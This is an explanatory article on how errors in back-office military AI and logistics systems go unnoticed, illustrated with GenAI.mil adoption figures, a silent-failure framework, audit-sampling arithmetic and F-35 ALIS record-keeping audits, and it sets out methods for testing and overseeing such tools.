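# How back-office AI fails unnoticed in military administration and logistics, and how to test and oversee it

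## What back-office military AI does and how its errors stay hidden

Back-office military AI, also called mundane AI, is artificial intelligence used for administration, personnel, maintenance planning and supply. Armed forces depend on this work, which includes paying people, posting them to units, keeping their service records, writing regulations and contracts, deciding when to remove an engine from an aircraft, and stocking the spare parts needed to put a working one back. The term excludes software that finds or attacks targets.

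The technology ranges from statistical models that forecast demand for spare parts to the large language models behind chatbots, which generate text from patterns learned in very large collections of writing. Most public evidence on military use comes from the US Department of Defense (DoD), which the US government has also called the Department of War since September 2025.

Anyone who fields a back-office AI tool, or has to judge whether it was tested properly, needs assurance, which is evidence gathered before and during use that a system does what it should within stated limits. Assurance is hard to get for these tools because they usually keep running when they are wrong. A wrong record or forecast looks like a correct one, so someone accepts it and bases the next piece of work on it.

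### Four kinds of work

DoD staff use chatbots to draft documents and look up rules. Emil Michael, DoD's chief technology officer, gave the example of an annual report to Congress. Staff load the source papers into a chatbot, which drafts in five hours what would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). Cameron Stanley, DoD's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that AI agents (chatbots set up for a particular task) now search the US Code for staff and are "replacing static manuals". An error in this work is a wrong sentence, such as one that gives last year's figure in this year's report or quotes a repealed rule as current.

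Personnel tools read service records. One might go through several thousand files to list the sergeants who qualify for a course. It may leave out a sergeant whose language certificate is in a scanned attachment, and nobody, including the sergeant, would have any reason to ask why.

In maintenance, a model uses sensor readings and repair history to estimate the chance that a part will fail soon, for example that a helicopter gearbox will fail within the next 50 flying hours. If the estimate is too low, a failing gearbox stays on the aircraft, and if it is too high, a sound one is sent to the workshop.

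Supply tools use past demand and planned activity to calculate what to order, such as how many brake assemblies a depot should hold for the winter. DoD's announced uses for its chatbots include supply-chain management for logisticians, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (2026). US Indo-Pacific Command is building a Joint Sustainment Decision Tool, which Stanley described as an AI layer for decisions about sustainment (keeping forces supplied and equipment running) and risk.

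These jobs use one another's output. A mechanic's repair entry becomes data for the failure model, the model's forecast is used to estimate demand for a part, and that estimate leads to an order. A language model then summarises the stock position for a commander. An error in the repair entry can reach that summary without any step malfunctioning.

### How much of it there is

As of February 2026, DoD had reported 378 AI use cases, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published that October. GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits the executive branch for Congress and defines a use case as a specific scenario in which someone employs AI. The total isn't a count of back-office tools. GAO's example of a use case is Maven, which identifies objects in imagery and video.

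Since December 2025, DoD has offered commercial chatbots to service members, civilians and contractors through a platform called GenAI.mil. It had almost 1.7 million users by the start of July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September, a senior official again gave the figure as 1.7 million, out of about 3 million personnel, and said roughly half a million used generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). Another official said that same week that the platform had had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The officials may have been counting different things. The figure of half a million daily users is the most useful for estimating how much AI-generated text and analysis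 enters the department's files.

Counts of agents vary more. In May, Stanley told Congress that over 60,000 agents had been deployed. In June, the Department of War (2026) reported "hundreds of thousands" within the platform's first six months. In July, Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported more than 100,000 custom agents. The counts probably differ partly because some include agents that were built but not deployed. Still, a department whose own figures differ by a factor of three or more will struggle to show that someone tested each agent, and a register of 378 use cases does not list each one.

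### Silent failure

A silent failure is a wrong output that no alarm, measurement or user flags when it happens, so later work relies on it. When a server crashes, by contrast, the screen goes blank or shows an error message, users call the help desk, work stops, and the log records the time of the failure. Detection delay, the time between an error and its discovery, is usually minutes for a crash but may be months for a silent failure, and some silent failures are never discovered.

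The British Post Office's Horizon accounting system is an extreme case from civilian administration. From 1999 onward it produced false shortfalls in branch accounts, which led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters, the people who ran local branches. Staff logged, audited and acted on the figures, but the auditors treated Horizon's output as a true record of the money. Horizon was ordinary accounting software and hardly counts as AI, but the independent researcher Priyanka Bajaj uses it as a leading example in *Evaluation Blindness* (August 2026), which formally defines silent failure.

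The definition starts from the measurements an organisation has in place: error rates, response times, test scores, user ratings. Each has a range of values that it takes when the system is healthy. For a system in state *s* and a set of deployed measurements *M*, Bajaj defines a detectability score:

- δ(*s*, *M*) = 1 if at least one measurement falls outside its healthy range;
- δ(*s*, *M*) = 0 if every measurement stays inside it.

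A failure is evaluation-blind when the system is failing and δ = 0. For example, the managers of a drafting tool might track uptime, response time and the share of drafts that staff accept. If the tool starts citing a superseded regulation, uptime and response time do not change, and staff accept as many drafts as before because the citations look right. The dashboard's figures are all accurate, but none of them measures whether the cited regulations are current.

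Bajaj then separates failures by what it would take to see them. Blindness is incidental when a suitable monitor was possible but nobody had installed it. The superseded regulation is an example, because software can compare each citation with the current index. Blindness is structural when no analysis of the available signals could distinguish the failing system from a healthy one. If a model recommends replacing a gearbox and the mechanics replace it, nothing in the model's data can show whether the old one would have lasted. Someone has to obtain a new kind of evidence, for instance by taking the old gearbox apart and inspecting it.

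The distinction is less sharp than the definition suggests. Bajaj's example of structural blindness is a programming error in a library for training language models, which a contributor found by comparing the code with a published specification. Anyone could have made that comparison earlier. A tester can still use the distinction to decide where to spend money and effort, by asking whether another line of software would reveal the error or whether somebody has to inspect the equipment, the person or the original paper.

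Bajaj also counted silent failures, meaning those that people discovered through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. They made up 19 (53%) of 36 incidents documented in court records, regulatory filings, company post-mortems and press reports. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, and the median time to detect them was about two hours. All five failures of evaluation itself were silent, and the median time to detect them was 30 days.

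The 53% is a weak estimate. Bajaj alone chose and labelled the incidents. A second rater agreed on the type of failure in all 20 cases that the two compared, but did not check the silent label. The five evaluation failures are silent by the paper's definition of the category, and without them the count is 14 of 31, or 45%. Even with a random sample of 36, the real share could be from about 37% to 68%, and this sample leans toward severe incidents and toward finance and law. There is also a bias in the other direction, because an error that nobody has found cannot appear in a list of incidents. The count supports only the conclusion that silent failure is common among serious, publicly known incidents, and it can't be used to estimate a rate for military tools.

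### What keeps an error hidden

Ground truth is the correct answer used to score an output, such as whether a part actually failed. In much back-office work, people learn it late or never. It may take years to learn whether the right officer got a post, and no one finds out how the rejected candidate would have done.

One type of error is often harder to notice than the other. A false negative is a case the tool should have flagged but didn't. In maintenance, these errors tend to come to light because the gearbox eventually breaks. A false alarm is a case the tool flagged but shouldn't have, and it is harder to notice in maintenance because the mechanic removes the sound gearbox and, with it, the evidence of the error. The reverse is true in personnel screening if the tool flags people who qualify. False negatives are then harder to notice because the people wrongly left out never get the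 chance to show they were suitable, whereas those wrongly selected turn up and struggle.

Missing ground truth also allows feedback loops, in which a tool's outputs change the records later used to train or judge it. If the maintenance database stores every removal as a failure, each false alarm is recorded as a correct prediction, and next year's model is trained on it. Missing ground truth hides drift too. Drift is a change in the data, the equipment or the model itself that makes a tool less accurate than when it was tested, and without fresh ground truth the only accuracy figure available is the old one. The change can come from a supplier. In March 2023, developers using the language model GPT-4 noticed that it had begun to follow instructions differently, although no update had been announced and no monitoring alert had fired. Bajaj put the detection delay at about 168 hours, and the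 evidence came from posts on a developer forum.

Errors also persist because they look like correct work. In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief that cited six court cases invented by ChatGPT. The lawyer's review had missed them because the citations had the right form. Wrong numbers are even harder to spot. On a stock sheet, a forecast of 410 brake assemblies looks as plausible as the correct 140. *Evaluation Blindness* itself contains such an error. One of its tables shows a credit-decision tool that has used up 50% of its permitted failures. The paper's formula gives 5% for the same figures, but few readers will redo the calculation when the table looks neat.

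Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes plausible errors even less likely to be caught. Experimenters have found it in experts as well as novices, which weakens any plan that relies on users to do the checking. When DoD added ChatGPT to its platform, experts told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*, that the tools promised more efficient work but posed risks unless users stayed vigilant. People find it hard to stay vigilant when most of what they check is right.

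Errors can also stay hidden because many people rely on an output without having seen where it came from. DoD is building a shared War Data Platform, which Stanley called the "single source of truth" for warfighting and intelligence. It already exchanges logistics and personnel data with other systems. Sharing can help people find errors, since more of them see each record and one may know it is wrong. But a planner three steps downstream sees only a quantity and a date. Faulty part records in the F-35 fighter's logistics system, for example, caused problems for mechanics who had not created them. Correcting the original record also does not correct the copies, briefings and orders that people have already made from it.

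Finally, nobody may be responsible for the end result. A clerk answers for the order, a data office for the platform, a company for the model and a commander for the unit's readiness. If the ordered part is wrong, each can show that their own step went as designed. GAO described DoD's arrangement as federated, meaning that a central office issues guidance and the services and agencies carry it out. Ownership is harder to establish for agents that staff build for themselves, because the builder moves to another post and the agent stays in use. When GAO surveyed ten DoD components about one AI case each, three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions, as Oliverio reported in *Pentagon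 AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

### Errors in circulation

A tool's error rate alone gives a poor idea of the damage it can do. A better measure is the number of undiscovered errors that sit in the files at any one time:

errors in circulation = cases per day × error rate × share missed by checks × days to detection

Suppose a tool processes 2,000 records a day and gets 1% of them wrong, or 20 a day. Human and automatic checks catch 40% of these errors, so 12 enter the files. If people take 90 days on average to discover such an error, the files hold 12 × 90 = 1,080 wrong records on a typical day, even though the tool's developers can truthfully report that it is 99% accurate.

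Because the formula multiplies its factors, halving any one of them halves the result. A model with an error rate of 0.5% reduces the total to 540, and so does a review process that misses 30% of errors instead of 60%. Cutting only the detection delay, from 90 days to seven, reduces the total to 84. This requires no improvement to the model, and a weekly check of records against their sources may cost far less than a new model.

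The formula describes a steady state, and it rests on some assumptions that a tester should check:

- The tool has been running for longer than the detection delay. A new tool starts from zero and adds 12 errors a day.
- People do eventually find the errors. If they never do, the total never levels off, and after a year it stands at 4,380.
- Errors arrive at a constant rate. Drift breaks this assumption, because a change in the data can raise the error rate overnight while the figure on file stays at 1%.
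- Each error counts once. If every wrong record feeds three other documents, more than 4,000 items need correcting.

The product also treats a misspelt name and a missing blood group as equal, so it makes sense to calculate serious errors separately.

If each of GenAI.mil's half a million near-daily users produced one document a day, the same illustrative rates would put about 270,000 faulty documents in circulation. The 1%, the 60% and the 90 days are assumptions, not measurements of that platform. An organisation without its own figures for these does not know how many errors its documents contain.

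### How many outputs to check

Getting those numbers requires an audit sample, a random selection of outputs that people check in full. Complaints cannot replace the sample because nobody has yet complained about the silent errors.

The size of the sample follows from a short calculation. If a share *p* of outputs is wrong, a randomly chosen output is right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the tester needs that probability to be no more than 5%. Solving for *n* gives

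*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

| True error rate | Sample needed for a 95% chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The size of the file hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. For an error rate of 1%, 299 cases are enough whether the tool has produced 20,000 records or two million.

By the same calculation, reviewers who check *n* outputs and find no errors can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. If they find no errors in 300 cases, the rate is probably under 1%, but a tool that gets one output in eight wrong could still produce no errors in a demonstration with 20 cases.

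Two problems commonly make this sample-size calculation unreliable. First, reviewers miss errors. If they recognise only half of the errors they see, a true rate of 1% looks like 0.5%, and the sample has to grow from 299 to 598. Second, an average can hide a high error rate in a small group. If reservists make up 5% of the personnel files, a sample of 299 contains about 15 of theirs. Even if all 15 are clean, the error rate among reservists could be up to about 18%. A tester who has reason to worry about a group needs a separate sample of it.

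A larger sample does not help where ground truth does not exist. One remedy is a shadow test, in which a tool runs beside the existing process and staff compare the two without acting on the tool's output. For example, if a model recommends removing a gearbox, the gearbox stays on the aircraft until its scheduled removal, when mechanics find out whether the model was right. The test takes time, and nobody can run it for a warning too serious to ignore.

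### Is administration the safe place to start?

Many people who work on military AI would find all this rather heavy for software that writes job descriptions. Their view has a respectable source in a study for Congress by RAND, a policy research organisation. *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2021), which summarises the study, places DoD's AI applications on a spectrum. At one end is AI in weapons, where the tempo is fast, an enemy interferes and failure is deadly. At the other is enterprise AI, such as software that manages health records in military hospitals. The environment there is controlled and slower, lost data may be recoverable, and the implications of failure "might be negligible".

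Michael made a similar case for GenAI.mil in June 2026. He said that there is "risk in everything", but that these users are average employees, not commanders in a war, and that much the same rules apply as to a web browser. DefenseScoop reported that DoD was starting with simpler uses and would move to harder ones as it gained experience. That order is sensible because, if staff over-trust a chatbot, the organisation can discover it on a low-stakes task such as writing a job description.

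Slow paperwork does harm as well. Chris Radich, an executive at the automation vendor UiPath, argued in Federal News Network's *Back office, front line* that combat power degrades when pay is wrong, parts are late or contracts stall. Radich has a commercial interest in automation, but his point does not depend on it. DoD's approval process for putting software on its networks can take up to two years, according to Edwards, so a tool may be out of date before anyone uses it. The clerks who use these tools also make mistakes. A fair evaluation would compare a tool's error rate and detection delay with those of the existing process, which few offices have measured.

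Radich's argument is also a reason to doubt that the stakes are low. If wrong pay and late parts weaken a force, they do so whether a clerk or a model caused them. The low-risk view is much more plausible for one error that somebody notices outside combat, with time to fix it, than for a thousand errors that nobody has noticed.

Tools also move from one category of use to another. Bajaj proposes limits on severity-weighted failures for each type of use. The limit is 20 per 1,000 requests for internal productivity, which includes summarising documents, and one per 1,000 for decisions with serious consequences. For errors of ordinary severity, a sample of 149 outputs with no failures is enough to support the looser limit with 95% confidence, while the stricter limit requires 2,995. A summariser tested against the looser limit for meeting notes needs testing against the stricter one once a clerk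 pastes its output into a promotion file. The software does not change when this happens, so no alarm signals the new use.

In the RAND study, Tarraf and colleagues' description of enterprise AI relies on data being recoverable, but they also found that DoD's data, where they existed, often lacked traceability, so people could not follow a record back to its origin. An office can undo a wrong entry only if it can find the entry, its source and everything based on it.

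## Checking the records a tool relies on: the F-35 logistics system

Someone has to check whether the records an AI tool will read are accurate before anyone tests the tool. A model trained on wrong records learns their errors, and testing may not reveal them because testers often score a model against other entries from the same database.

Mechanics, pilots and supply staff for the F-35 fighter use the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), a set of more than 65 applications for maintenance, parts supply, mission planning and training. Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's main contractor, developed ALIS.

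ALIS is conventional software, but its lessons apply to AI because much of the trouble lay in the records, and any program that relies on a wrong record can fail in the same way. An AI tool may be even less able to catch such errors, because it has only the database, while a mechanic can see that a part is sound and overrule the software.

### One part without a logbook

Some F-35 parts come with an electronic logbook, a file that records the part's history and how many flying hours remain before it must be replaced. The contract requires Lockheed Martin to deliver spare parts ready to install, with their logbooks. Many came without one, according to the *Audit of F-35 Ready-For-Issue Spare Parts and Sustainment Performance Incentive Fees* (2019) by the DoD Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog.

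| Base | Period | Parts delivered | Without a usable logbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luke, Arizona | June 2018 | 263 | 213 (81%) |
| Hill, Utah | 17–30 September 2018 | 74 | 59 (80%) |
| Beaufort, South Carolina | September 2017 | 132 | 58 (44%) |

These figures cover single periods at three bases, so they do not give a rate for the whole fleet. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, sometimes failed to create or send a logbook, or entered wrong data. Military staff also caused faults in the records when they removed, installed or transferred parts without following the procedure.

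A missing logbook led to a wrong official record in several steps:

1. The part arrives. The rules tell staff to set it aside and work through a seven-step process to repair the record. If that fails, they send an "action request" to Lockheed Martin, which charges DoD for dealing with it. Staff sent more than 15,000 of these requests between December 2015 and June 2018.
2. The squadron needs the part before the record is ready. Maintainers judge it safe and install it. The programme's own instruction forbade this, but maintenance commanders at Luke and Hill issued local policies that allowed it.
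3. ALIS finds no valid logbook and signals that the aircraft should stay on the ground. Someone with authority decides to fly it anyway.
4. ALIS cannot count the part's flying hours without a logbook, so maintainers keep count on a spreadsheet or a whiteboard. Luke staff used a whiteboard in July 2018 for a seat survival kit, which is a critical safety part.
5. After the flight, someone types the hours into the logistics system.

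If the survival kit has 100 hours left before three two-hour flights, and nobody copies those flights from the whiteboard to the official record, the record will still show 100 hours when only 94 remain. The Inspector General described such mistakes as a safety concern for aircrew but did not say they had caused any accident.

ALIS raised an alert about the original error. The failure became silent when people worked around that alert, because the later mistake in the recorded hours triggers no alert. That mistake could keep a part in use past its limit and lead to someone's death, which is worse than losing a flight because an aircraft was grounded unnecessarily.

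The alerts were so common because, under F-35 policy, an aircraft must be electronically "complete" to be cleared, with a record in ALIS for every installed part that needs one. If an aircraft has *n* such parts, and each independently has a probability *q* of a faulty logbook, the chance that all the logbooks are in order is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For an illustrative 200 parts and a 1% fault rate, that is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so roughly seven aircraft in eight would trigger an alert even with 99% of records accurate. On 16 July 2018, one unit at Luke had 172 problems with parts records, spread across 20 of its 22 aircraft.

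### What users told GAO

For GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), auditors visited five of the ten US F-35 locations, chosen to cover the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps and to include training, testing and operational bases. Users at all five said that ALIS had become faster over the previous five years, but that electronic parts records were frequently incorrect, corrupt or missing. They also said that ALIS often signalled that an aircraft should be grounded when maintainers knew its parts were safe and correctly installed.

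During six months of 2019, users at one location counted between zero and 400 record problems a week. They said their leaders commonly let an aircraft fly with more than 20 faulty or missing records. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2020), testimony to Congress that July, described these leaders as accepting operational risk to meet mission requirements.

Users at all five locations kept their own records of information ALIS should have captured, such as inspection deadlines, partly because they did not trust its data. Staff at one location estimated that this took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year, equivalent to about three to five full-time jobs. Another location had 20 people working full time to track ALIS problems and press the contractor to solve them.

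All this evidence is testimony from users at five sites that were not randomly selected. But the users came from three services and did different jobs, and the Inspector General's delivery counts support what they said about missing logbooks.

Some users worried that squadrons would get used to ignoring alerts and miss a real one. For example, if bad records cause 400 alerts in a week and a real defect causes one, a maintainer who dismisses them all is right 99.75% of the time. The maintainer would have no reason, based on that week, to check alerts more carefully.

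A commander told GAO that maintainers normally had to fix data problems before a flight, but that in wartime the squadron would fly without fixing them. Records could therefore get worse just when a force relies most on a tool trained on them, and a test on peacetime data would not show it. Users at another site said that people had learned ALIS on the job and developed their own ways of operating it. The same field in the training data may therefore mean different things at different bases, even when every base fills it in.

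### How bad records made performance look good

Part of Lockheed Martin's fee depended on how many hours F-35s were available to fly, and the company collected and reported those hours itself. The programme office paid nearly $32 million of the $38 million on offer for 2017 and the first period of 2018. The Inspector General found that the hours were inflated and that nobody in the government had verified them.

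Maintainers' workaround for missing logbooks inflated the availability figures used to score the contractor. Luke reported its 20 aircraft with faulty parts records as available on 16 July 2018 because maintainers had installed the parts anyway. Had they followed the programme's instruction, all 20 would have counted as unavailable, and the contractor's score would have fallen.

Those availability figures were arguably accurate as a description of the aircraft, which did fly, and in October 2018 the programme office formally allowed flights with such parts. But they were wrong as a measure of the contractor's support, because Lockheed Martin got credit for work that military staff had done to make up for its incomplete deliveries. For any field a model will use, a tester should ask what the number is supposed to measure and whose work changes it.

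Lockheed Martin could also ask the programme office to add hours for events beyond its control. After lightning struck one aircraft in July 2018, the office added 744 hours (31 days). Government representatives at the bases were supposed to validate such requests, but the 14 the auditors interviewed said they had supplied no information on the hours. The adjustments raised the fees from $21.2 million to $31.9 million. The $10.6 million difference is an increase of about 50% on the original fees. The audit reports it as 33%, which is its share of the final fees.

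That $10.6 million comes entirely from the adjustments, and it is a potential overpayment because some of the added hours may have been justified. Nobody could work out how much the missing logbooks added to the fees, because the programme office did not track the hours that aircraft flew with parts that lacked them. Its officials said that more than half the fleet was flying with such parts on any given day.

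The labour cost was just as hard to see. The Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees contractors for DoD, estimated that dealing with parts that lacked logbooks had cost up to $303 million in military staff time since 2015. It multiplied the number of problems in Lockheed Martin's data by an average labour cost of $7,000 to $11,000 per problem. The published inputs do not reproduce that total, since 15,000 requests at $11,000 each come to $165 million. The Inspector General thought the method reasonable but could not determine whether the contractor's data were reliable. The $303 million is best read as a ceiling. Only a small part of the cost was tied to specific people, 27 of them at three bases, whose reassignment had cost more than $1.3 million.

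GAO found that DoD's statistics also obscured groundings caused by ALIS problems by attributing them to supply or maintenance. The few sites that kept their own figures reported losing between 0.5% and 9% of possible flight hours to ALIS-related problems. Officials at two of these sites said their figures excluded cases where a commander had overruled the software. A model trained on the official causes would learn that these aircraft lacked parts and might recommend buying more parts, even though some aircraft were grounded only because they lacked a correct file.

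### A million lost parts

DoD's records of where its F-35 parts are have been no better than the logbooks for parts that somebody has in hand. The countries that fly the aircraft share a global pool of spares, which DoD owns and the contractors manage. The parts are kept in more than 50 facilities outside the contractors' main sites, and DoD did not track them in its own property system.

According to GAO's *F-35 Program* (2023), one contractor had lost, damaged or destroyed over a million of these parts since May 2018, worth more than $85 million. The average value of about $85 suggests that many were small items such as bolts and screws, but the losses also included 34 actuator doors worth over $3.2 million, or roughly $94,000 each. The programme office had reviewed less than 2% of the losses. In October 2022, the contractor still had more than 900,000 of the parts to report to the office.

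Military Times (2023) quoted GAO's warning that the true quantity and value of lost parts "may be significantly higher". The programme office answered that it knew where the "vast majority" of parts were (Dayton Daily News, 2023). Both statements could be true, because a million fasteners may be a small share of the parts pool. But the programme office had no complete list of parts when auditors asked for one in July 2022, so it could not prove its claim.

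Many of the losses went unreported because DoD offices and the contractors disagreed about whether the spares counted as "government-furnished property". If the spares did not count, the contractor had no duty to enter them in the system that DoD uses to track losses. Someone who counted losses in that system would have found few and might have concluded that the pool was in good order. In March 2023 DoD proposed a contract change to settle the matter, and the contractor rejected it within two weeks, according to the follow-up notes to GAO's *F-35 Program* (2023). All four of GAO's recommendations on the subject were still open at the last recorded contact, in July 2025.

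### The records in 2025 and 2026

By December 2025 DoD still lacked independent records. Lockheed Martin was supposed to complete a receiving report for the parts it delivered, listing details such as part and serial numbers. According to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Oversight of Contractor Performance* (2025), the programme office did not enforce this because the company said it would be too difficult and take too long. The programme office and Lockheed Martin agreed instead that the reports would be built from ALIS, which the company controlled, so an agency cannot use them to check the company's data independently.

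The Defense Contract Management Agency had no access to the inventory data, although the contract required that access. DoD had also suspended until 31 December 2026 the agency's power to demand corrections to Lockheed Martin's property accounting or to withhold payment over it. An official said the company would not have signed the June 2024 contract without the suspension. Half of the 24 government representatives at F-35 bases reported problems with access to systems or data. One said they could not do 60% of the job without full access to ALIS.

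Squadrons were also taking parts from some F-35s to keep others flying. One Navy squadron moved 89 parts in four months. Each move gives staff another chance to lose or corrupt a logbook, yet 22 of the 24 representatives did not track how often it happened.

The programme office has since begun to count its property. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (June 2026) found that inventories through fiscal year 2025 covered only equipment worth more than $1 million. The office was not verifying all the data in its property records, and its 2026 counts relied on data that contractors gave officials during site visits. The office plans to spend another $7.3 billion on spare parts and repair materials by 2031, and to improve the modelling that determines what to buy. GAO warned that without accurate records DoD may buy parts it already owns.

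The fee calculations also still depend on adjusted figures. From 2020 to 2023, adjustments to the share of time that aircraft could perform all their missions moved Lockheed Martin into a higher payment band in 19 of 39 performance periods. The company collected over $55 million for this measure, compared with an estimated $30 million under the raw figures. GAO found that the reasons for the adjustments appeared valid under the contract. The adjustments may be fair to the contractor, but because an adjusted rate reflects who was to blame for a grounded aircraft, a model that estimates how many aircraft can fly needs the raw rate.

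DoD has been upgrading ALIS since January 2020 and renaming it the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). Both names are in use, and the December 2025 audit still refers to ALIS. For years DoD had no standard for how well the system should work, so testers mainly checked whether each new version did better than the last. GAO asked for performance measures in 2014, and DoD documented a set in April 2026, according to the updated status notes for GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020). The measures include how quickly users can complete certain maintenance tasks and how the system affects the share of aircraft fit for a mission. GAO accepted them and closed its recommendations.

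This is progress, because DoD can now detect a system that is slow or grounds too many aircraft. But neither measure would reveal a false logbook. A maintainer can enter the wrong hours quickly, and an aircraft that flies on an expired part still counts as fit for its mission.

### How to check records before a tool uses them

A tester can check the records before anyone trains or buys a model, and the work takes more patience than technical skill. The tester first lists the fields the tool will read. For a gearbox model, these might be the serial number, flying hours, date of removal and reason for removal.

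The next job is to count physical items against the records, in both directions. Auditors pick records and look for the items, which tests existence, and then pick items from the shelf and look for their records, which tests completeness. Comparing totals is not enough. Suppose the database lists *R* items and a share *e* of them cannot be found, while a share *c* of the real items has no record. The number of items that appear both on the shelf and in the database is *R*(1 − *e*). If *T* is the true number of items, the same group is also *T*(1 − *c*), so

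*T* = *R* × (1 − *e*) / (1 − *c*).

If 10% of records have no item and 10% of items have no record, *T* equals *R*, so the totals match despite both kinds of error.

The DoD Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2023) is a useful model for checking such records. Auditors took 217 F-35 part numbers from the inventory list and checked them at four locations. They found at least one error for 41 of the part numbers, or 19%. The rate was 26% at Eglin Air Force Base (22 of 85) and 3% at a Lockheed Martin depot (1 of 32). The auditors did not choose the sample at random, so these rates apply only to the parts they checked. A random sample could be used to estimate the error rate for the whole database.

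The causes they found also show what to look for. The most common, affecting 22 part numbers, was a potentially unsupported adjustment, in which someone had changed a quantity, condition or serial number in ALIS without evidence of a real delivery or issue. Eleven had errors because Lockheed Martin had compiled the list over several days while parts kept moving, so the records and the count should refer to the same moment. Two were being shipped and did not appear in ALIS, so a count should cover parts in transit and at repair shops. It should also include cheaper items, because a $1 million minimum would exclude the $94,000 actuator doors.

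In a February report on an Air Force system for equipment pods, GAO (2026) verified all 187 records for one Raytheon site. Keeping accurate records for one site is much easier than for a global pool of spares, but the result shows that a tester need not accept a 19% error rate as normal.

Software can do much of the next check, which measures missing and contradictory fields. It should report the share of blanks for each field by site, because a field that is 98% full overall may be empty for an entire unit. It can also search for entries that cannot both be true:

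- one serial number on two aircraft at once
- a part that is both installed and in a warehouse
- remaining life that goes up with no overhaul on record
- a part that has gained fewer hours than its aircraft has flown since installation

These searches find only some of the errors. Many people type a zero when a form will not accept a blank, so a missing value can look like a real one. Two databases will also match on a wrong number if the number was copied from one to the other. Some of the F-35's ALIS applications had separate databases that conflicted, so an auditor could detect errors by comparing them.

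The tester should then list the workarounds that users keep, such as spreadsheets, whiteboards, old systems still in use, local memos that permit exceptions, and jobs that exist only to chase errors. The tester should ask users "what do you check before you trust this screen?" rather than "do you follow the procedure?", and promise that nobody will get into trouble for the answer. For each workaround, the tester needs to know which field it replaces, when it began, and who copies the result back into the official system.

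A workaround, such as a private spreadsheet or whiteboard, is a warning sign about the official record, but either record could be wrong. The tester should take a sample of cases where the two disagree and inspect the part itself or its original paperwork. Banning the spreadsheets before this check would be a mistake because it would remove the best evidence of where the database fails, and possibly the only correct copy of the record.

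Finally, the tester traces who uses each field. One practical method is to take a record known to be wrong and follow it through every system, report and payment that relied on it. For the F-35, the result might look like this:

| Field | Who supplies it | Who relies on it | What an error can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining life of a part | ALIS, or maintainers by hand if the logbook is missing | Maintainers | Leave an expired part on an aircraft |
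| Reason for a grounding | Squadrons and the contractor | Staff who decide what to fix | Send money to spare parts when the record is at fault |
| Available hours | Lockheed Martin | The programme office, which sets the fee | Reward support that the contractor did not give |
| Number and location of spares | Contractors | Buyers and planners | Lead DoD to buy parts it already owns |

If the supplier of a field's data gains or loses money depending on the value, that field deserves the strictest check, using evidence the supplier did not produce. The tester can also use the trace to see whom to warn when a field turns out to be unreliable.

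Before counting errors, an office should decide how many it will tolerate, or it will be tempted to accept whatever it finds. If a field has more errors than that, the office can remove the field from the tool, restrict the tool to sites whose records passed, or wait for the records to be corrected. Corrections may take a long time. In 2019 DoD agreed to complete a full inventory of government property in the F-35 programme by the end of that year, but six years later the Inspector General still listed the recommendation to do so as open.

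## Testing a tool that predicts equipment failure

Armed forces have traditionally replaced parts after they break or on a fixed schedule. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) gives the example of a new tyre every 30,000 miles or three years. Predictive maintenance means replacing a part shortly before it would have failed, which requires a forecast for each part. Once a mechanic replaces a part because of a forecast, there is usually no way to tell when it would have failed, so accurate records alone can't show that the forecasts are right.

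### From a sensor reading to a removed part

A typical failure predictor works in five steps:

1. Sensors record how the equipment behaves. On a helicopter gearbox, accelerometers measure vibration and magnetic plugs collect metal particles from the oil.
2. Software reduces the readings to a few numbers, called condition indicators, such as the strength of the vibration where two gears mesh. It adds the part's age, flying hours and repair history.
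3. A model turns these numbers into a risk score, for example a 6% chance that a pump will fail in the next 100 flying hours. The model learned how to weigh them from earlier parts whose fate somebody recorded.
4. The software compares the score with a threshold and raises an alarm if the score is higher.
5. Someone decides whether to inspect the part, remove it or leave it alone.

The US Air Force uses two kinds of model to predict equipment failure, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center. It uses one to look for patterns in past component failures and the other to look for signs of deterioration in an aircraft's sensor data. Failure history can show that pumps of a certain age tend to fail, but it provides no direct evidence of a particular pump's condition. Sensor data does, but only for faults that change the readings.

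Hardin reports in *Rapid Sustainment Office's CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit* that the Air Force has made its Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant (PANDA) software the system of record for predictive maintenance. This makes PANDA the official source of forecasts, but it is not evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose an air force has 1,000 hydraulic pumps of one type, and 10 of them will fail in the next 100 flying hours. A tool catches 80% of the failing pumps and raises false alarms on 5% of the sound ones.

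| | Pump will fail | Pump is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 50 | 58 |
| No alarm | 2 | 940 | 942 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

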